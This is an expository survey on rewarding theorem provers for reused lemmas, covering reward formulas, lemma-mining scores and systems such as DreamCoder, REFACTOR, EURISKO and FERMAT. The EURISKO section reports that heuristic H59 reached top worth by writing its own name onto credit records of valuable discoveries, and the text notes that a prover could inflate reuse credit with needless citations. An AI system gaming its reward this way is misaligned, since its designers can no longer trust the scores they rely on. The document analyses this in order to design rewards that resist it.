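# Rewarding theorem provers for lemmas that get reused

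## What a lemma library is and what it means to pay for reuse

Automated theorem provers are programs that find mathematical proofs. Many current ones pair a large language model, which writes candidate proofs, with software that checks them. Such a prover can store the intermediate results it proves, called lemmas, in a library and cite them in later proofs. Several research groups have also tied the prover's reward, or a lemma's place in the library, to how often later proofs use the lemma. They hope the prover will build up general tools, as mathematicians do. It is less clear whether counting uses selects for general tools, and the answer depends a good deal on how uses are counted.

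### Proof assistants, kernels and lemmas

A proof assistant is a program in which people or machines write mathematics in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Lean and Isabelle are widely used examples. People writing Lean proofs usually type tactics, short commands that each transform the current goal, for instance by splitting it into cases or applying a known theorem. Lean turns the tactics into a complete logical object called the proof term. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the proof term and accepts or rejects it, as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains in its account of Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof. If the kernel is sound, it will not accept a proof of a false theorem, however many mistakes the language model makes.

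A lemma is a proved statement that serves as a step towards something else. Logic itself draws no line between lemmas and theorems, so the difference is one of role: a target theorem is a statement that someone has asked the prover to prove, and a lemma is one that the prover invents. In this small Lean example, two theorems share a lemma:

```lean
lemma consecutive_even (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
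  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    have h : (k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1) = k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) := by ring
    rw [h]
    exact dvd_add ih (dvd_mul_right 2 (k + 1))

theorem three_in_a_row (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) :=
  dvd_mul_of_dvd_left (consecutive_even n) (n + 2)

theorem sum_of_products (m n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ m * (m + 1) + n * (n + 1) :=
  dvd_add (consecutive_even m) (consecutive_even n)
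```

The symbol ∣ means "divides", so the lemma is that a whole number times its successor is always even. The proof is by induction: the claim holds for 0, and moving from k to k + 1 adds 2(k + 1), which is even. The first theorem extends this to three consecutive numbers and the second to the sum of two such products. Each proof takes one line because it reuses the lemma.

A lemma library is a store of proved statements that a prover can cite in later proofs. Human volunteers write Lean's main library, Mathlib. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) treats searching Mathlib for the right lemma as central to any nontrivial automated proof. This report is about libraries that a prover fills for itself.

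A lemma is used when it appears in an accepted proof, and reused when it appears in the accepted proofs of at least two different theorems. The lemma above is reused, with a reuse count (the number of accepted proofs that cite it) of 2. The distinction matters because a prover often uses a lemma in the proof it wrote the lemma for and may never use it again. *DreamProver* (2026) cites an audit of LEGO-Prover, a system with a growing library, that found no clear evidence of effective reuse.

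### Why proofs need lemmas

In principle, proofs don't need lemmas. Logicians call the step that brings a lemma into a proof a cut, and Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that, in standard systems of logic, every cut can be removed. Removing cuts can make a proof longer, because a copy of the lemma's proof replaces each citation of the lemma. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) works through a simple case, a proof shaped like a binary tree of depth d that cites the same lemma at every leaf. Removing the lemma can create 2^d copies of its proof. At depth 10, 1,024 copies of a 100-line proof take up more than 100,000 lines.

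When lemmas rest on other lemmas, the growth in proof length from removing them compounds. *Introducing Quantified Cuts in Logic with Equality* (2014) states the known worst case, in which a theorem has a proof of length n with lemmas, but its shortest lemma-free proof has length 2_n. Here 2_0 = 1, and each later term is 2 raised to the power of the one before. The sequence runs 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next number has 19,729 digits. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) recounts a concrete example that the philosopher George Boolos gave in 1984, a derivation that fits on a few pages with a handful of lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

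Ordinary mathematics is less extreme. *Studying proof data with proof theory* also classifies the cuts in Mathlib and finds that 74% are linear, meaning that the proof uses the intermediate fact once. Such a step organises a proof without shortening it. It may still have made the proof possible to find, by breaking one hard search into two easier ones, but a prover rewarded by reuse count would earn no credit for it.

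### The usual reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that the reward in theorem proving is typically binary, 1 if the kernel accepts the finished proof and 0 otherwise.

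*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. Each training round draws 256 theorems, and the model writes 32 candidate proofs of each. The method then compares each candidate's reward with the average for that theorem. If 8 of the 32 pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each accepted proof scores 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while each failed one scores 0.25 below it and becomes less likely.

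Now suppose a prover with this reward is given the theorem about three consecutive numbers. It can prove that one formula directly, or it can state `consecutive_even` as a lemma and cite it. Both proofs earn 1. If the lemma later allows one-line proofs of twenty other theorems, the twenty attempts that cite it each earn 1, but the attempt that invented it earns nothing more. That attempt would have earned 0 if it had proved the lemma but failed to prove the target theorem. The reward still encourages building a library to some extent, because a prover with a good library succeeds more often and training reinforces whatever it did when it succeeded. But this mostly trains the prover to cite lemmas rather than invent them.

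Some rewards may even discourage a prover from proving a lemma in more generality than the target theorem requires. AlphaProof's reward is not quite binary, because Hubert and colleagues subtract 1 for every tactic to favour short proofs. Where a proof splits into independent parts, only the longest branch counts. A more general lemma could therefore lower the reward if it lengthens that branch.

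### Adding a term for reuse

A reuse reward adds a second term to the first:

R = r + λ · S

In the reward r + λS, r is the ordinary proof reward, S is a score computed from later uses of the lemmas the attempt added to the library, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. If r is 1 for proving the target theorem, S is the reuse count, and λ is 0.1, a lemma that six later proofs cite adds 0.6. An attempt that proved both the lemma and its target then receives 1.6, and an attempt that proved only the lemma receives 0.6. At λ = 0.5, the same lemma adds 3, three times the reward for proving the target, and training would push the prover to produce lemmas whether or not it proved its targets. A designer can also leave S out of training and use it only to decide which lemmas stay in the library.

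The formula means little until we define what counts as a use. In the Lean example, `consecutive_even` occurs three times across two proofs, so it has 3 citations but a reuse count of 2. Automation makes uses harder to count. A tactic such as `simp` can apply a lemma that the author never named, so a search of the proof text will miss a use that appears in the proof term. A proof can also cite a lemma it does not need. Some methods therefore measure how much shorter a set of proofs becomes when a lemma is proved once and cited, counting the length of the lemma itself.

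It also matters which proofs count. Uses in proofs of target theorems that come from outside are the safest to reward. If proofs of the prover's own lemmas count as well, the prover creates some of the reuse it is rewarded for. A stricter designer would count only uses in proofs of held-out theorems, which played no part while the library grew, but would then have far fewer uses on which to base the reward.

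A score computed at the end of one problem misses any later reuse of its lemmas. A score that counts reuse over months comes long after training has changed the model that did the work, and it favours old lemmas, which have had more time to collect citations. The designer therefore has to choose how long to count reuse, and also who gets the credit. It can go to the attempt that stated the lemma, the one that proved it, or the one that found it in the library and cited it. Rewarding the inventor encourages new lemmas, while rewarding the citer encourages use of old ones, which a large library may need more.

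A library built on such a score may fill up with lemmas of little use. A trivial lemma is true and easy to cite but saves almost no work. An over-specialised lemma is true but too tied to one problem for any other proof to use. A circular lemma restates the target theorem, so citing it makes no progress even though the kernel accepts the proof.

### How strong provers treat lemmas

Two provers that each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad rely heavily on lemmas. One of them, ByteDance's system, described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), writes lemmas before it attempts the main theorem. For each difficult problem it keeps a pool of lemmas, recording each one's statement, proof, difficulty and dependence on other lemmas. In the setting that uses the most compute, the system starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem and tries to prove or disprove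 each one. Those it proves enter the pool, which holds several thousand facts after some days. Seed-Prover then ranks them by how rarely its proof attempts succeed, how relevant a language model judges them to be, and how long their proofs are. It discards irrelevant lemmas and those with short proofs, and uses a few hundred of the best in the final attempt.

This ranking values lemmas by difficulty, on the grounds that those with a low success rate often turn out to be crucial. It does not depend on how many proofs have cited a lemma. As *DreamProver* points out, the pool also does not carry over from one problem to the next.

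*Aristotle* (2025) describes Harmonic's prover, which plans its lemmas from an informal proof. A language model writes the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, recasts it as a chain of lemmas with very short proofs, and translates their statements into Lean, correcting them when Lean reports errors. A search algorithm then attempts the lemmas before the target theorem. If the search still fails to prove the target, the system marks and keeps the lemmas it has proved and asks the model for more. In large runs, Harmonic also retrains the model between rounds on its own search traces, so experience with one lemma can help with another. This retraining changes the model but doesn't add lemmas to a library.

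Neither system's published training scheme rewards reuse. The same is true of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, AlphaProof, and three more Lean provers: *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), ByteDance's successor system *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. Laboratories do not publish everything, so one of them may have tried a reuse reward privately. Several of the published schemes reward or penalise other properties of lemmas.

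| Prover | Main training signal | Treatment of lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from Ren and colleagues | 1 or 0 | Early in training, a penalty for leaving planned lemmas out of the final proof |
| *Seed-Prover* | 1 or 0 | A formatting penalty that encourages lemmas before the main theorem |
| *Leanabell-Prover-V2* | Success or failure, with trials of finer rewards | None |
| *Aristotle* | Training on proofs that the search found, after a filter for nontriviality | Proofs of intermediate goals also serve as training examples |
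| AlphaProof, from Hubert and colleagues | −1 per tactic | None |
| *Seed-Prover 1.5* | +1 or −1 | A separate planning model earns +1 only for plans with at least three lemmas that pass checks of validity and quality |
| *LongCat-Flash-Prover* | Outcome of the task, with checks against altered theorems and invented axioms | One of the training tasks is to sketch a proof that rests on helper lemmas, whose own proofs come later |

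The Leanabell trials may help explain the preference for simple rewards. Reinforcement learning with a reward based only on success or failure raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 63.1% to 68.4%. Adding a reward based on the number of tactics helped slightly, while rewards for the power of the tactics and for their effect on the open goals did slightly worse than the success-or-failure reward alone. None of these rewards concerned lemmas, so the trials provide little evidence about reuse. More recent work on finer rewards, such as *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), assigns credit to each tactic, again within a single proof.

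Two smaller provers come closer, because they reward lemmas directly. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to verify programs in Lean by splitting a goal into simpler lemmas. A split gets no reward unless the proof of the goal cites every lemma and random tests find no counterexample to any of them. If it meets both conditions, its reward increases as the lemmas get simpler relative to the goal, measured by the number of logical and program operators in each. In their worked example, a goal with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. If only the harder lemma counted, the reward would be 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56, but the formula also gives some weight to the other one. The reward doesn't depend on how many later programs a lemma would help with, and a general lemma may score worse if it takes more operators to state.

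The closest work in this group to a reuse reward is an older paper that uses Isabelle. In *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) gave their model a reward of 1 for each correct lemma it proposed and proved, even when it failed to prove the target theorem. They discarded examples in which a proposed lemma directly implied the theorem, and deleted lemmas that the proof didn't need. Of the lemmas the model proved in training, 37.7% were new to the dataset. With 16 attempts per theorem, the pass rate on their main test set rose from 40.8% to 45.5%. A fairer comparison is with a model that never proposed lemmas, which reached 43.4%. On a second test set of newer theorems, the two models were almost level, at 39.5% with lemmas and 39.4% without. The reward also doesn't depend on reuse, so a correct lemma gets 1 whether only one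 proof needs it or forty could share it.

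## Mining lemmas from finished proofs: counting uses and counting savings

Rewarding a lemma for reuse requires counting its uses in later proofs. An existing library already contains thousands of finished proofs that show which statements depend on which. Years before provers used language models, researchers searched such libraries for lemmas worth naming. Their scores ranged from a count of a lemma's uses to a full account of the proof steps it saves.

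### Uses and effort in HOL Light

In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) searched the core library of the proof assistant HOL Light, which had 2,239 named theorems, and Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, which had 23,323. The kernel had accepted many more statements while checking these proofs, about 8.9 million for the core library and 1.7 billion for Flyspeck. Earlier studies had found that people chose which theorems to name unevenly. The libraries contained duplicates, and authors repeatedly proved some strong lemmas without naming them.

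Kaliszyk and Urban computed three numbers for each lemma. U counts the routes through the dependency graph from the lemma up to named theorems, and so measures use. D counts the routes down to axioms and named theorems, a rough measure of the effort of proving the lemma again. S is the number of symbols in the statement. They combined the three in a score:

Q = U × D / S

A lemma with 6 routes up, 10 routes down and 12 symbols scores 5. With 24 symbols, it would score 2.5. The formula penalises size because a HOL Light statement that is twice as long is often just two lemmas joined by "and".

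The program named the top-scoring lemma and then recalculated every score, repeating this up to 10,000 times for the core library. Routes stop at named statements, so once a lemma is named, its close neighbours lose much of their credit. Recalculating the scores therefore helps to keep variants of one popular fact out of the library.

Kaliszyk and Urban then gave the lemmas to an automated system that selects promising premises for each theorem and runs provers on them for 30 seconds at a time. With lemmas ranked by Q, the system proved 58.8% of 1,954 theorems from the core library. Ranking by U/S, which leaves out effort, gave 52.5%, and ranking by D/S, which leaves out use, gave 44.9%. How often a lemma was used helped predict its value, but it predicted value better when combined with the effort of proving the lemma again.

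The gain depended heavily on which proofs could be mined. Without mined lemmas, the system's best 14 methods together proved 63.1% of the theorems. The rate rose to 76.5% in a test that Kaliszyk and Urban called cheating, in which the prover could use lemmas that first appeared in the original proof of the theorem it was attempting. Excluding those lemmas lowered the rate to 66.2%, but the mining still drew on proofs written after the target theorem. The strictest test mined only the proofs that came before each theorem, and the rate rose from 61.7% to 64.8%. This test used every tenth theorem, about 195 in all, so the gain was roughly six theorems.

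Adding mined lemmas helped only up to a point. On a sample of 1,796 Flyspeck theorems, the system proved 28.8% with only the human-named theorems and 36.8% with 60,000 mined lemmas. With all of the roughly one million available lemmas, it proved 21.0%, fewer than with the named theorems alone. Useful lemmas could look trivial. One new proof relied on three lemmas, including 1 − a + a = 1 and −1 × −1 = 1. Kaliszyk and Urban suggest that an easy special case can direct a search better than the general theorem it comes from.

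### What a lemma saves

The product U × D is a heuristic. A more principled score asks how much shorter the proofs become. Suppose that a lemma's proof has n steps, a citation costs one step, and u proofs each cite the lemma once. Without the lemma, every one of those proofs repeats the n steps, for a total of un. With it, the library contains the n steps once and the proofs contain u citations, for a total of n + u. The difference is the saving:

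saving = un − (n + u) = (u − 1)n − u

The proof of `consecutive_even` in the earlier Lean example has six tactics, and two theorems use the lemma, so it saves (2 − 1) × 6 − 2 = 4 tactics. One of those theorems cites the lemma twice. If that theorem would otherwise have needed two copies of the proof, u should count citations rather than theorems, so u is 3 and the saving is 9 tactics.

The formula is equivalent to (u − 1)(n − 1) − 1, so a lemma has a saving of −1 if only one proof uses it, however long its own proof is, or if its own proof has only one step, however many proofs cite it. A lemma with a 100-step proof and 3 uses saves 197 steps, while one with a 3-step proof and 50 uses saves only 97.

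This calculation assumes that each proof would otherwise have repeated all n steps, but a proof that needs only a special case might have needed fewer. Savings also overlap. If one lemma's proof cites another, the value of the second depends on whether the first is in the library, so adding up their savings can count the same steps twice.

The choice of what to count as a step matters too. Kaliszyk and Urban derived the same expression for the links in a dependency graph. If a lemma rests on d premises and u theorems depend on it, naming it replaces du links with d + u, a reduction of du − d − u. Lemmas chosen this way led to proofs of only 47.3% of the core theorems, against 54.5% with no added lemmas. On Flyspeck the method produced the smallest dependency graph but still lagged well behind the best scores. Kaliszyk and Urban attribute this to the method ignoring how many small steps it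 takes to prove the lemma itself, which may be one or a thousand for a lemma with two premises.

Human libraries contain many lemmas that save nothing. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (Wernhard and Zombori, 2025) analysed 27,233 theorems from set.mm, the main library of Metamath, a proof assistant with a very simple language. Its formula for savings also counts the hypotheses a citation must supply. For a theorem with r citations, a proof of size n and a hypotheses, each cited once in the proof, the saving is r(n − a) − n. With one hypothesis, this is the formula above. Among theorems that other proofs cite, 12% had a negative saving and 10% had a saving of zero. Wernhard and Zombori suggest that the theorems with zero saving break up longer proofs. Like the facts that Mathlib's proofs use only once, such lemmas may still make a proof easier to find. *Lemmas*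 (Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues, 2023) lists that benefit separately from shorter proofs, and the saving formula leaves it out.

Compression still picks out some of the same lemmas that people do. Wernhard and Zombori expanded the proofs of 17 theorems until no lemmas remained, then ran a compression algorithm on the result. Of the statements the algorithm stored, 34% were already in set.mm. Its output was about 30% larger than the human version.

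AI-written proofs achieve less of the available saving than proofs in Mathlib do. *Studying proof data with proof theory* measures how much a proof could shrink if it proved each repeated piece once and reused it, and what share of that reduction it achieves. The share is 73% in Mathlib and 31% in a collection of 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. Among proofs that call no automation, the gap narrows to 86% against 55%. Intermediate claims make 40% of OpenAI's proofs larger than they would be without them, against 13% in Mathlib. Rewarding savings would therefore address a weakness in AI-written proofs, but rewarding provers for stating more lemmas might make it worse.

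### Description length in DreamCoder and Stitch

Programs have the same problem as proofs, with library functions in place of lemmas. Researchers who build program-writing systems often choose the library by its description length, the total amount of information needed to write down both the library and the programs that use it. The best library minimises

length of library + total length of programs rewritten with it

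A function is worth including if it shortens the programs by more than it adds to the library, as in the saving formula. But description length comes from probabilities, so the number of bits needed to cite a function can vary. Naming one of 16 equally likely functions takes 4 bits, while naming one of 1,024 takes 10. A rarely used function therefore makes every program slightly longer, because the other functions take slightly more bits to name.

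Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built *DreamCoder* around this objective. In its "wake" phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. In the first "sleep" phase, it rewrites those programs to expose shared patterns and adds to its library the patterns that most reduce the description length. In the second, it trains a neural network to guide the search, using its past solutions and random programs built from the library. *DreamProver* borrows this cycle for theorem proving.

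One of DreamCoder's tasks was to sort a list of numbers. After six rounds, it took under ten minutes to find a solution with five function calls. The same program has 32 calls when written with only the original functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

A library makes programs shorter but gives the search more options at each step. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of likely functions at each step. With 10 likely functions and a 12-step program, there are 10^12 candidates. If 5 new functions halve the length, there are 15^6, or about 11 million. If it takes 990 new functions to halve it, there are 1,000^6, or 10^18, a million times as many as with the original 10. The neural network helps by reducing the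 number of functions that look likely. The same tradeoff may explain why Kaliszyk and Urban's system did worse with every Flyspeck lemma available.

Stitch, a later system described in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022), looks for patterns more directly. It starts with an almost empty pattern and fills in one part at a time, leaving holes where programs differ. In one example it arrives at 3 + (α × β), where α and β stand for whatever each program puts there. It drops a partial pattern when no completion of it could beat the best pattern found so far.

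According to *AbstractBeam* (2024), which builds on Stitch, the search favours patterns with a high product of length and frequency. In the notation for lemmas, that product is un. It subtracts nothing for storing or citing the lemma, so a lemma with a 100-step proof and a single use scores 100, although its saving is −1. An overestimate can be useful for guiding a search, but as a reward it would give a prover credit for every long lemma it used only once.

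### Learning from human choices: REFACTOR

In *REFACTOR*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to imitate the way people pick out theorems. They took a Metamath proof that cites a theorem and replaced the citation with the theorem's own proof. The network was trained to mark the part of the longer proof that came from the theorem. Every citation in the library could provide a training example with a known answer. They tested the network on theorems that had never been the answer in training.

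The largest network marked exactly the right part in 19.6% of test cases. Zhou and colleagues listed the 1,923 statements that occurred most often as complete subproofs, and only 1.7% of them were theorems in the human library. The first percentage is a success rate over proofs and the second is a share of a list, but the gap still suggests that frequency alone is a poor guide to what people choose to name.

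Some of the network's wrong answers, and some of the parts it marked in unmodified human proofs, were valid new theorems, 1,923 in all after duplicates were removed. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the library's proofs to use these theorems wherever they fitted. This produced 159,376 uses, an average of 83 per theorem, and removed 407,539 nodes from the proofs.

The uses are distributed very unevenly, which the averages don't show. Only 684 of the new theorems were used at all. One of them accounts for 60,705 uses, or 38% of the total, and it shows only that "φ and A = B" is a well-formed formula. Metamath proofs have to prove that formulas are well formed, so such facts come up constantly. Zhou and colleagues highlight the sixteen theorems that came from the unmodified human proofs, which were used 733.5 times on average. Two of the sixteen, also statements about well-formed formulas, account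 for 98% of those uses. Across the whole library, each use removed fewer than three nodes on average.

The new theorems nevertheless helped a prover. With five minutes per theorem, Holophrasm, an existing neural prover for Metamath, proved 557 of 2,720 test theorems after training on the original library and 632 after training on the rewritten one. The marginal gain (the number of extra theorems a prover solves with the lemmas at equal compute) was 75, compared with only 9 for the lemmas chosen by frequency.

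The successful proofs also used a wider range of lemmas than the rewriting did. They used 141 different new theorems, none more than 17 times, and 31% of the proofs cited at least one. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from having the theorems available, because the rewritten library also changed the prover's training data. Training the same prover on synthetic theorems, without extracting any lemmas from proofs, had raised its score to 600.

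### Save-value and generated theorems

Mining does not require a human library. Wernhard (2026), in *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures*, used a program that writes its own proofs from three axioms of propositional logic, with no target theorem. Its basic step takes proofs of A and of "A implies B" and produces a proof of B. Wernhard then compressed the results into a graph that stores each distinct subproof once, and ranked the subproofs by their save-value:

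save-value = (r − 1) × n

Here r is the number of places in the graph that refer to the subproof. The size n counts the subproof's own steps but not those inside other stored subproofs that it cites, so no step is counted twice. The save-value is the saving formula with the length of each citation counted as zero. It therefore gives trivial lemmas higher scores than they would get if citations added length. For example, a one-step subproof with 10,000 references has a save-value of 9,999.

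Wernhard compared the ranking with 1,374 propositional theorems from Metamath to see whether highly ranked lemmas were mathematically interesting. In one list of 9,877 lemmas, half of the first 64 by save-value matched one of these theorems. Simply ranking the formulas with the least nesting first gave more matches up to roughly the first 64 to 128 entries, after which the save-value ranking caught up. Every lemma on the list already had at least two references, so the comparison shows only how well save-value ranks lemmas that are already reused.

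Wernhard also supplied lemmas from the top of several such lists to four existing provers, which had up to an hour for each of the 1,374 theorems.

| Theorems proved, from Wernhard | No lemmas | 100 lemmas | 1,000 lemmas | 12,000 lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vampire | 1,023 | 1,290 | 1,179 | 1,064 |
| E | 906 | 893 | 999 | 935 |
| Prover9 | 289 | 353 | 438 | 297 |
| leanCoP | 90 | 527 | 607 | 609 |

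The lists come from different sets of generated proofs, so the columns differ in more than the number of lemmas. Even so, the best number depends on the prover. LeanCoP does not reuse its own intermediate results, and it gained the most. Vampire, which generates and keeps lemmas as it works, did best with 100 lemmas and lost most of the benefit with 12,000.

The comparison is nearly compute-matched. Generating the proofs behind the 100 lemmas took about 26 minutes, or roughly one second per test theorem, though on a different machine. Some of the gain required no proving, because 62 of the 1,374 theorems were special cases of one of those lemmas. These 62 could explain less than a quarter of Vampire's 267 extra theorems. With the list of 12,000 lemmas, 254 theorems were special cases, which could account for nearly half of leanCoP's improvement.

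### Past proofs and future ones

A score based on finished proofs predicts future value only if later theorems resemble earlier ones. In *Direct cognition problem*, Gromov and Evdokimov (2026) generated proofs from three axioms of propositional logic, chose ten lemmas that those proofs could share, and tested the lemmas on 30 proofs from a separate catalogue. All 30 became shorter, saving 90 of their 412 steps in total. Proving the lemmas took 27 steps, so the net saving was 63. This is good evidence of transfer within one small area of logic, but it does not show that the lemmas would speed up proof search, which Gromov and Evdokimov treat as a separate question.

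A lemma's past use can be a poor guide to its future use when the subject changes. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, call the usual approach retrospective compression, because it picks the library that best shortens the solutions found so far. Prospective compression picks the library with the highest expected value over the whole series of tasks, including those still to come. Under the prospective rule, a lemma used once so far can rank above one used ten times if the next problems are likely to need it.

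Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested which rule better describes people. Participants built black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from a few basic shapes and operations, and could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later tasks. In the first experiment, 30 people worked through 14 patterns, each extending an earlier one. Retrospective compression works well on such a series, and both the algorithm and the participants chose helpers nearly as good as those chosen with full knowledge of the tasks.

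The second experiment gave another 30 people 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in a group shared a hidden component, but none was a convenient starting point for the others. The participants' helpers shortened the full set of solutions more than the retrospective algorithm's did, and again came close to the helpers chosen with full knowledge. They also beat the helpers chosen by a language model, GPT-5.2, whether or not it was given the earlier tasks and solutions.

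The researchers designed the second series to favour foresight, so it shows that retrospective scoring can fail but not how often it fails in mathematics. They also pooled the participants' choices and kept the most common helpers, which filters out individual mistakes and may make people look more far-sighted than the typical participant was. They did not build a program that forecasts future tasks, which a prover would need to compute a prospective score. Without a forecast, a prover can credit a lemma only after the proofs of new theorems use it.

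## EURISKO and FERMAT: scoring discoveries by what is built on them

A program that invents its own concepts and theorems has no target theorems to judge them against, so it has to score them itself. It can base part of each score on what it later builds on that concept or theorem. Researchers tried this decades before language models.

### Misplaced credit in EURISKO

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that modified and combined ideas from set theory to make new ones. AM reached arithmetic and prime numbers, but Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that after its first 200 discoveries the share of good ones fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. It had started to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat blamed AM's heuristics, the rules of thumb for choosing what to try next, because he had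 written them for sets, not numbers. His next program, EURISKO, could invent new heuristics as well as new concepts.

Lenat's (1983) program EURISKO kept a record for every concept and heuristic. Each record named the person or heuristic that had created the entry and gave the entry's worth to the program, from 0 to 1,000. This worth depended on, among other things, how little computing time the entry had wasted, how many interesting analogies EURISKO had built with it and how many modifications of it had been fruitful. For example, while preparing for a war game about spaceships, EURISKO tried to draw analogies between energy guns and other weapons. These attempts produced little, and the worth of the energy gun entry dropped from 500 to 400.

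H59, one of the first heuristics EURISKO created, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see why at first. Whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, gives a slightly different version, in which the heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest worth and put its name in the field for their creator.

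Lenat's paper gives no formula for passing worth from a discovery to its discoverer. After hearing Lenat speak about the program, Sleeman (1983) asked in an email how it assigned credit and blame, calling this "clearly critical". H59's rise implies that EURISKO credited whichever heuristics were named on the record, whether or not the discovery had depended on them, and heuristics could edit the record. For example, if a heuristic's worth were the average worth of the entries that named it, H59 could have reached 950 by adding its name to entries worth 950. A high worth could also have helped it run more often, because EURISKO preferred heuristics with higher worth when other considerations were equal.

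The problem was hard to fix because heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to a level that the rest of the system could not modify. A theorem prover's credit records need the same protection, because the kernel doesn't check which attempt wrote a lemma or how many proofs cite it. If separate code counts the citations in accepted proof terms, a prover cannot forge a use, but it can still earn credit by citing a lemma that nobody needs.

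EURISKO later won the war game's national tournament twice, but this is weak evidence that its scores worked by themselves. About every 12 hours of running time, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics that looked invalid and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

### Dividing by all the children: AGInT

A later program, AGInT, counted the results derived from each theorem but also considered how many of them were dull. Sutcliffe and Gao present the system in *Automatic Generation of Interesting Theorems*, and their overview, *AGInT*, sets out the steps. An automated prover derives consequences from a set of axioms. Filters score each consequence on properties such as the size of its derivation, the number of symbols in it and whether it combines symbols that do not usually occur together. A ranking stage then adds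 a score for usefulness, and a final stage removes redundant theorems. The remaining theorems become starting points for another round.

The formula for usefulness, from *Usefulness*, is

usefulness = number of interesting children / number of children

A theorem's children are the formulas that the prover infers directly from it. In set theory, the theorem union(X,X) = X (combining a set with itself gives the same set) is useful, while X = X is redundant and not often useful.

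A simple count of children could easily rank X = X above union(X,X) = X, which would be wrong, because X = X applies to everything. Suppose that X = X has 1,000 children, 20 of them interesting, and that union(X,X) = X has 40 children, 10 of them interesting. X = X has more of both, but dividing the number of interesting children by the total gives it a usefulness of 0.02, against 0.25 for the theorem about unions. Every uninteresting child lowers the score, so a theorem can't score well just by being easy to apply. The saving formula also gives X = X a low score, but because its proof is so short.

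The ratio can overrate theorems with few children. A theorem with a single child scores 1 if that child is interesting, four times the score of union(X,X) = X in the example, so an over-specialised lemma with one use could get the highest possible score. The ratio also depends on which children AGInT's filters classify as interesting, so a mistake in the filters affects the parents' scores too. *Automated Generation of Interesting Theorems* reports that the system can find interesting theorems that human experts had not singled out, but that result is for the filters and the ranking together.

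A prover with target theorems could instead score a lemma by an outside standard, the fraction of proof attempts citing it that are accepted. Libraries of finished proofs don't contain failed attempts, so the prover would have to keep its own log of them.

### FERMAT

People designed AGInT's measures by hand. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn a better measure. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory one step at a time. The theory is a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, in which each entry links to the entries made from it.

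Nine kinds of action make definitions. One repeats an operation, which turns "add one" into addition and addition into multiplication. Another introduces "there exists", which turns the statement y = x × z into "x divides y". Others combine two definitions, fix one of the inputs or count the cases that satisfy a condition. Four more kinds make conjectures, for example that one definition implies another or that nothing satisfies a definition. The program can also try to prove or disprove a conjecture. For number theory, FERMAT does this with Z3, an existing automated solver, with a limit of two seconds.

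The program earns a reward of 1 when it produces an entry on a list of known mathematics, and 0 otherwise. The list for number theory has 180 concepts, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook. A second list has 67 entries about a finite field, in this case a number system with 27 elements. Some ideas are on a list more than once because a program can reach them in different ways. For instance, it can define even numbers as numbers divisible by 2 or as numbers that are double another number. A score of 10 may therefore represent fewer than 10 different ideas.

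Most actions earn no reward, so FERMAT guides the program with an interestingness measure, a short Python function that scores every entry. At each step, the program scores the existing definitions and samples from them, favouring high scores. It then tries out a random selection of the actions that apply to the sampled definitions, scores the entries that would result and picks one action, again favouring high scores.

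Tsoukalas and colleagues searched for good measures with a method they call EvoAbstract. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best measures so far and writes new ones. Each new measure guides 16 episodes of theory building, and its fitness is the number of known entries that those episodes find. Four populations of measures evolve separately, over 64 rounds in total. The measures are programs, and every eight rounds a language model also picks out reusable subroutines from the better ones and puts them in a library for later programs to call. The comparison was the same search without the library, which is a version of FunSearch, an earlier evolutionary method.

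### How the measures compared

The final test ran 64 episodes of 60 seconds from each of three starting theories. The smallest had only zero, the successor function ("add one") and equality. The second had basic arithmetic, and the third had the building blocks of the finite field. The hand-designed measures came from HR, a theory-formation program published in 2000. The table gives the average number of known entries found per episode.

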